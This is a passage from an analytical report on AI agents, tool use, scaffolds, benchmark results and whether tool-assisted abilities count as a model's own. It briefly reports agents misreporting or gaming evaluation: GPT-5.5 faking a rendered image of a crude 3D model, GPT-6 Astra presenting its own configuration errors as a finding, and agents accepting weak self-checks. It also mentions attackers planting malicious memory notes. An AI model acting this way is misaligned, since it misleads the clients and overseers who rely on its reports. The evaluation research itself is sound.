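Just having the tool available could also lower accuracy. Before the training, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.2% when it had the tool, and some of the new errors were on questions where it never called the tool. A module's description takes up part of the model's context and can distract it, so a module can affect answers even when the model doesn't use it. Qwen3-VL, whose developers had already trained it on this tool, improved from 53.0% to 61.2% when it had the tool.

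Ma and colleagues then examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after training, with or without the tool. It hadn't called the tool on 271 of them. The researchers checked 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. On the other 99 questions, the model enlarged the wrong part of the image 52 times and the right part 47 times. In 37 of those 47 cases, the enlarged image contained the answer but the model still answered wrongly. In the other ten, the detail was still too hard to make out.

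If the checked sample is typical, missed calls, badly aimed calls and misread results account for about 311 of the 370 failures, or 84%. Calling the tool might not have corrected all of these answers, but the tool's limits clearly caused the failure in only ten cases. Adding a small reward for calling the tool mainly changed how often the models called it. These were small models with a single tool, and larger models may well coordinate better, as Qwen3-VL's improvement suggests. For the models tested, though, premise 4 was a much bigger problem than the quality of the module.

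### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 real freelance projects, including floor plans, animated advertisements and web games. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent passed on six projects (2.5%).

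These agents already had tools: some could operate a desktop computer, and others worked through a command line. GPT-5 passed four projects with the command line and two with the desktop, so the extra access didn't help, though the numbers are too small to prove much. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of all the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete work in 35.7%, and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some agents delivered videos that were far too short, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Checking a video's length is easy, so a missing tool probably doesn't explain that mistake.

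By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Agents had tools throughout this period, so access to tools alone can't explain the rise. Better models can't fully explain it either, because the scaffolds also improved. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a separate critic. The critic inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The center found this useful because agents tended to overrate their own work.

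Separating the causes would require running the 2025 models in the newer scaffold. The closest available comparison is between Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%, and Fable 5, which scored 15.8%. Both ran in Claude Code with the same added tools. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project against $50 for Opus 4.8, mostly because its tokens cost more, but the difference in scores still suggests that the model mattered a great deal.

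The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an agent, which it tuned until the agent's pass rate for earlier models matched the human rate of about 3%. The agent then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to detect this, and current agents are still weak at operating 3D software. A module for judging work can therefore have the same weaknesses as the model it is supposed to help.

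### Judging the work and dropping a bad plan

Epoch AI tests agents on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two best models met 65% of the requirements. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, set a token limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The code interpreter worked properly, but the agent misinterpreted the results.

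In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard for employees, though Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is especially damaging in a model that coordinates modules, because if it thinks its draft is good, it has no reason to call a module that might improve it.

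*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a case in which agents did get good criticism. Researchers gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and a budget of thousands of dollars. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

The agents had several automatic reviewers, which identified many of the same problems as the human experts. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, written by members of the team, the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. They had given up their most ambitious aims within the first day. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* adds that the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer and that each run used less than half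 of its $3,000 budget.

This evidence comes from only two papers, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. However, agents behaved similarly on a larger set of research tasks in *Into the Unknown* (2026). They accepted weak checks of their own work in 58 of 64 submissions. In 34, they recognized that they had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a worse solution instead of fixing it.

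The critic may have worked better on freelance projects because its complaints had clearer remedies. A worker told that a caption covers a logo can move the caption, but a research agent told that its experiment doesn't answer the research question needs a better experiment, and the reviewer may not have one to offer. The freelance scaffold also made the worker keep revising, whereas the research agents could decide that a caveat was enough.

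More revision isn't always better, though. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) describes a small test in which four models could inspect and correct their drawings. In all eight scored runs, the final drawing was worse than an earlier version. Gemini 3.6 Flash reviewed its Mona Lisa 22 times, but its best version came at around the fifth review. A scaffold can solve this problem by saving the highest-scoring version when a program can measure similarity to the original, but most research plans have no such score.

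Agents working in groups still have these problems. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports on 936 studies by agents that exchanged critiques and code over 12 weeks. Only 20% of the studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of recent papers by people. The agents' work scored higher for rigor, but discussion alone didn't ensure it. Running the code revealed flaws that reviewers who read only the text had missed.

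Coordination is improving quickly where results are easy to test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system. An agent can test whether an operating system starts and reads the disk, so it gets regular evidence about which parts of its plan have failed.

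### When training takes over a scaffold's job

Some scaffolds become unnecessary because developers train models to do the same work, a change called absorption here. The clearest case is the instruction to think step by step, which reasoning models no longer need. They still use a scratchpad, but they have learned in training to do so without being told.

Developers can also train a model to do a tool's work without calling it, as DeepMind did when it trained a network on Stockfish's evaluations. Cui, Dong and colleagues (*Tool-to-Self*, 2026) tried this with three visual tools, which read text, convert charts to data and locate objects. They collected questions that a small model got wrong by itself but right when it saw a tool's output. They used these questions to teach the model to call the tools and to predict their outputs.

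They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, gradually taking the tools away. At first the system returned the result of every tool call, but the chance of returning one fell steadily to zero over 500 rounds. When the system withheld a result, the model had to write a prediction of it and continue from there. The tool still ran in the background, and the model earned a reward for matching its real output as well as for answering correctly.

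The finished model needed no tools. It averaged 74.3 on a set of visual tests, compared with 70.8 for a model that had the same starting point but ordinary reinforcement learning without tools. Of the questions that the other model got wrong and that tools could have fixed from the image as the model sees it, the finished model solved 42%. With ordinary tool training, the figure was about 14% by the end.

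However, training can't absorb information that never reaches the model. Software often shrinks a large photograph before the model processes it, which may make a distant license plate unreadable, but a zoom tool can go back to the original file. For questions like this, Cui and colleagues found almost no absorption until they gave the model a higher-resolution image. Similarly, a model can learn to multiply or read a chart without a tool, but it can't learn a delivery address in training if the customer enters it afterward.

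The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a general reason to expect absorption in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers often build their own understanding of a problem into an AI system, which helps at first. Sutton argued that general methods that can use more and more computing power, above all search and learning, do better in the long run. In chess, for example, massive search outperformed programs based on human ideas about strategy, and it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

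Robotics may be a recent example. Anthropic did not explicitly train Fable 5.2 on many of the robot tasks it can now do. It still beat most systems built specifically to control robots in a test with a simulated two-armed robot, according to the company's announcement, quoted by thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. It scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for the previous version.

Sutton's argument counts against some add-ons much more than others. A loop that always divides a goal into subgoals contains an engineer's idea of how planning works, and a model may learn a better one. A code interpreter contains hardly any ideas about the task and lets the model use more computation. Stockfish relies heavily on search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends. If the pattern continues, hand-written coordinators will probably disappear sooner than general tools. But the essay generalizes from past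 research, and an engineer can't use it to predict how long a particular scaffold will stay useful.

### Which view absorption supports

Absorption is awkward for the engineering view, because if agents stop submitting bad plans because developers trained a new model, connecting components didn't close the gap. Defenders can reply that the components were part of the training. *Tool-to-Self* used visual tools as teachers, and Anthropic trains Claude on successful runs with its own tool formats. This is a good argument for building modules, but defenders who make it concede that modules aren't enough.

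The opposing view was right that more modules would not by themselves give agents judgement. The research agents had good reviewers and made poor use of them. But this evidence doesn't show that closing the gap requires a different architecture. Agents went from six freelance projects to about 99 in 13 months, with no sign that they needed a different kind of network to do it. Fixed weights are still an obstacle, because what an agent learns about coordinating one firm's work doesn't enter the weights until someone retrains the model.

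A third view, that training closes the gaps, fits the evidence on coordination best. But research decisions are as hard to grade as the decision whether to open a second bakery, because if an agent abandons a research direction on the second day, nobody finds out what that direction would have produced.

ARC-AGI-3 allows a rough comparison of how much training and scaffolds contribute. In ARC's own scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and the later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Astra scored 99.9% in a different scaffold that let it keep its own reasoning. The new model added about 55 points and the scaffold another 37, so even a much better model gained a lot from a change of scaffold.

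## Whether a tool-assisted ability counts as the model's own

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's adapter and 62.7% with ARC's standard scaffold. Both figures are accurate, but people disagree about which one describes the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers pointed to the adapter, which rival developers can't use, as a reason for the higher score.

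The same disagreement affects premise 5, that a system with all the faculties has general ability in the sense that matters. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra's release began the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

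### A test with ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. Each of the ten broad abilities counts for a tenth of the total score, partly to avoid assuming which ones matter most in an AI. A score of 100% counts as AGI.

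| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

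Khoja and Hiscott sorted these missing points by difficulty. Many come from tasks that most people find easy. In one test of memory storage, an examiner teaches the AI an invented cipher, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks it to encrypt a message. In another, a user mentions a new body weight and a week later asks for a calculation that depends on it.

The rules for these memory tests require a new session and forbid external tools. If the ban covers saved notes, a model with fixed weights must score zero on the tests and cannot get more than 90% overall. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system with 90% overall and zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

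The scores are now out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would surely do better on some parts. For example, GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes. The paper relates this ability to ARC-AGI-3, where Astra did very well in either scaffold.

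### Strengths that cover weaknesses

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for a strength that makes up for a serious weakness elsewhere. They think contortions make an AI look more general than it is and can mislead people about when AGI will arrive.

The first example is using a long context window in place of long-term memory. A programmer can load an entire codebase into the context, and the model's answers can then seem to come from having learned the project. But this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on very long tasks.

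The second example is using search in place of recall. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding false statements, which required an error rate below 5% on a set of factual questions answered without tools. A search engine can correct many such errors. But according to Hendrycks and colleagues, relying on search hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably access the knowledge in its weights, and it has no store of its own experiences that it keeps up to date.

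The paper doesn't object to every module. It suggests that long-term memory might take the form of a LoRA adapter, a small weight adjustment like those Doc-to-LoRA produces, if the adapter kept changing to incorporate new experiences. An add-on that changes the weights might therefore earn the memory points, while a file of notes would not. Xu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between memos and internalized memory.

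The test's examiners turn tools off for arithmetic, common sense and memory, but turn search on for questions about current affairs, such as who the US president is. This exception is sensible, because a model with fixed weights has to look up last week's news. It also has to look up what a user said last week, so the same reasoning would justify letting it consult its notes.

### Why chain of thought escapes the label

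A critic of the definition asked why chain of thought isn't a contortion too, since the model uses its strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. GPT-5 took the test in "Auto" mode, in which it sometimes writes a chain of thought before answering, so some of its points probably depended on one. The theory of serial depth supports the critic, because writing lets a model do more steps in sequence than a single forward pass allows.

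Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a chain of thought needs no outside program, and that people also talk themselves through problems. But the test already gives models some help that a person wouldn't get. One part asks the AI to remember a short list and then reverse it or remove an item. A person would have to do this from memory, but the list stays in a language model's input as text. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text.

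The critic also gave an example from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which creatures called tines are each about as intelligent as a wolf. Four or five of them form a pack, exchange thoughts through high-pitched sound, and together make one person as intelligent as a human. An examiner who separated the pack and tested one member would find only a wolf's intelligence. Engineers might similarly build an AI from parts that are stupid on their own. A test that switches off some of the parts could then fail a system that thinks as well as a person.

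This is a good argument against assuming that a mind must be a single object, but it doesn't follow that any set of connected parts is a mind. The members of a pack depend on one another for nearly all their intelligence, whereas Stockfish plays just as well with no language model attached.

### Four ways to draw the line

Efficiency is a doubtful criterion for separating contortions from real abilities, though Hendrycks and colleagues do complain that long contexts are inefficient. Stockfish took 40 milliseconds to find the mate in the endgame described earlier, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens about a single move, so by this criterion the engine would be the real ability and the chain of thought the contortion. The critic adds that training a model is extremely expensive. Token prices also keep falling, and a price drop shouldn't make an ability the model's own.

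Brittleness shows how far an ability extends, but not whether it belongs to the model or to its tool. Stockfish's help becomes unreliable as soon as the rules of chess change, whereas a person who really understood chess would cope. However, DeepMind's chess transformer, whose skill is all in its weights, is just as brittle.

Counting only the abilities in a model's weights gives a clear answer. It also matters when a developer publishes a model, because anyone who copies the weights gets those abilities. But this criterion excludes the scratchpad, and it can include things that look like tools. Percepta's transformer runs ordinary programs inside its weights, and someone might one day build Stockfish into a language model in a similar way. It would be odd to say that the model had learned chess just because an engineer had put the program in its weights.

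The last candidate criterion is availability, which counts an ability as a system's own if the system uses it whenever needed, without being asked. One of the memory tests already uses this criterion, because the AI has to apply a user's preferences unprompted. Reasoning models meet it for chain of thought, which they write without instructions.

Some abilities in the weights fail this test. The critic once asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to restructure some code. The model followed the instructions exactly and made the code much more confusing. When the critic asked afterwards whether the change had been a good idea, the model said no. It could judge the design, but its judgement didn't affect the work until someone asked for it.

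Availability comes in degrees and depends on the scaffold as well as the model, so this criterion won't always give a yes or no answer. It still handles these cases better than the other three criteria, and two philosophers proposed something similar long before language models existed.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a person's thinking can take place partly outside the head. They start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape rotated by 90 degrees takes a player about a second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits.

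Now suppose a player has a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the button does. Clark and Chalmers think we would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and the button does the same job outside the head. Their general claim, known as the parity principle, is that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking when it happened inside.

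Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns belief. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and also goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

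They don't accept every written record as a belief, and they list four features that make Otto's case clear:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three criteria crucial but are unsure about the fourth, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. By these criteria, the internet is not part of most people's memory.

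Clark and Chalmers also answer an objection much like the case against modules. The objection is that real thinking consists of what a person can do anywhere, and everything else is an add-on. They imagine a future module that plugs into the brain and provides extra short-term memory. They say its work is as much a part of thinking, while it is connected, as anything that was there before. Their test is whether the resource is reliably available when the person needs it.

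### Being connected and being part

The essay led to a long debate, and *The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010) collects many of the responses. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that something can be coupled to a mind without being part of it. For example, a metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room gets warmer. The strip and the air affect each other through the heating system, but only the strip bends. They also joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

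The critics add that thoughts have meaning by themselves, whereas marks in a notebook mean something only because people agreed on a language. This part of the objection is hard to apply to language models because philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a network has meaning by itself, so the distinction may not separate the model from its notes. The thermostat example applies more easily. When a scaffold copies Stockfish's move into a model's context, Stockfish's search doesn't become the model's reasoning.

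Another objection reverses the parity principle by holding that if a process wouldn't count as thinking outside the head, moving it inside shouldn't make it count. A skeptic can then accept that the implant and the button are alike and conclude that neither one thinks. People could likewise agree that an external chess engine and a copy of Stockfish inside a model's weights are alike, but disagree about whether both or neither belong to the model. Choosing between the two principles requires a view on whether minds can extend beyond the head, which is what the argument was supposed to settle.

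Defenders can reply that Clark and Chalmers list further conditions because coupling alone isn't enough. Clark and Chalmers also conclude that Otto himself is best seen as a system made up of his body and his notebook, not that his brain has started to remember the address.

People use the word "model" both for the network and for the product built around it. An agent with a memory directory can know how a firm numbers its invoices even though the network's weights contain nothing about the firm. Two people who disagree about whether the model has learned the rule may therefore both be right, if one means the product and the other means the network.

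### Applying the conditions to notes and engines

Otto's four conditions fit a memory directory fairly well and a chess engine badly.

| Condition | Memory directory that the model writes | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|
| Regular use | Mostly met if the scaffold tells the model to look there first | Met only in chess, and only if the model calls the engine for each move |
| Easy access | Met if the file names make the contents clear | Met if the model writes the position correctly |
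| Automatic acceptance | Usually met | Usually met |
| Earlier acceptance | Met for notes that the model chose to save | Not met, because each answer is new |

Whether the first condition is met depends on the product. Anthropic's standing instruction to check the memory directory first makes Claude's use of it more like Otto's use of his notebook. If a model often answers without searching its notes, there is less reason to count them as part of what it knows.

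Automatic acceptance isn't always desirable. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe something that another person had secretly written in his notebook. Attackers create the same problem for agents by planting malicious notes. The fourth condition, which seems to exclude such notes, may fail to do so because the agent often saved them itself. A note can therefore meet all four conditions even though the agent's owner wants to delete it.

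A chess engine is more like the Tetris button than the notebook, because it carries out a process rather than storing beliefs. A Tetris player presses the button to answer their own question, looks at the shape, and decides where it goes. A model that copies Stockfish's move has made hardly any of the decision. It contributes more when it compares several of the engine's suggestions and explains one to a beginner.

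The parity principle implies that a system combining a language model with Stockfish thinks about chess, while Adams and Aizawa's argument implies that the language model itself doesn't, however closely it works with the engine. Both sides expect the combined system to play superbly until someone disconnects the engine or changes the rules. No experiment on the system's performance would therefore show which side is right, so it makes more sense to choose a test according to what someone wants to find out.

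### Matching the test to the purpose

A company that wants to know whether an agent can manage its accounts should test the whole system, with the calculator, database and notes that the agent will have at work. Testing the network alone would underestimate what the agent can do. The same applies to someone assessing whether criminals could misuse a model, because criminals can attach tools too. For a forecast, it is also worth trying better scaffolds than the current one.

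Explaining an ability, or predicting how far it will extend, requires results with and without the modules. If an agent plays chess well only when it has Stockfish, its results are poor evidence of how it would play a variant in which rooks move only a few squares. Good results without Stockfish would give more reason to expect the agent to adapt.

Critics of Astra's 99.9% score had a valid objection, because a fair comparison between developers needs the same conditions for everyone. But OpenAI's adapter only preserved Astra's own reasoning, so the score is a reasonable measure of what an agent built on Astra can do in these games.

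A model can also get credit for another model's work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An unreleased model found the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. As AGI Society points out, Astra couldn't necessarily do alone what several systems achieved together. The division of labor hardly matters, though, for a forecast of what OpenAI's systems can do together.

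*Humanity's Last Exam* shows why it helps to publish scores both with and without tools. The exam has 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge, some with images. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The tools included web search and code execution, and the scaffold summarized the context every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of three million. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site.

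The difference of 7.9 points is about 200 questions. Without tools, Mythos Preview missed about 1,080, so tools reduced its failures by less than a fifth. This suggests that missing facts and faulty arithmetic caused only a minority of its mistakes, although some of the answers may not be online. The difference is also a net figure, since tools can introduce errors too. It combines the effects of search, code and extra room to work, so Anthropic would have to add these one at a time to find out which helped.

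Publishing a model's score only with tools or only without them makes comparisons misleading. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without them, so the two look nearly equal. When both have tools, Mythos Preview is 7.5 points ahead. Claude Fable 5 scored 59.0% without tools, according to Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, which quotes Anthropic's results.

On other tests, most of the score depends on tools. GDP.pdf consists of 100 prompts about real PDF documents. Fable 5 passed 29.8% of them without tools, but thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports 72.7% with an internal scaffold and 87.6% with Python. If all three figures use the same pass mark, ordinary software could fix most of Fable 5's failures, which probably came from the difficulty of reading dense pages as images. The highest figure is the relevant one for an office where Fable 5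 can run Python, while a developer putting the model in a phone app without tools should expect something closer to 29.8%.
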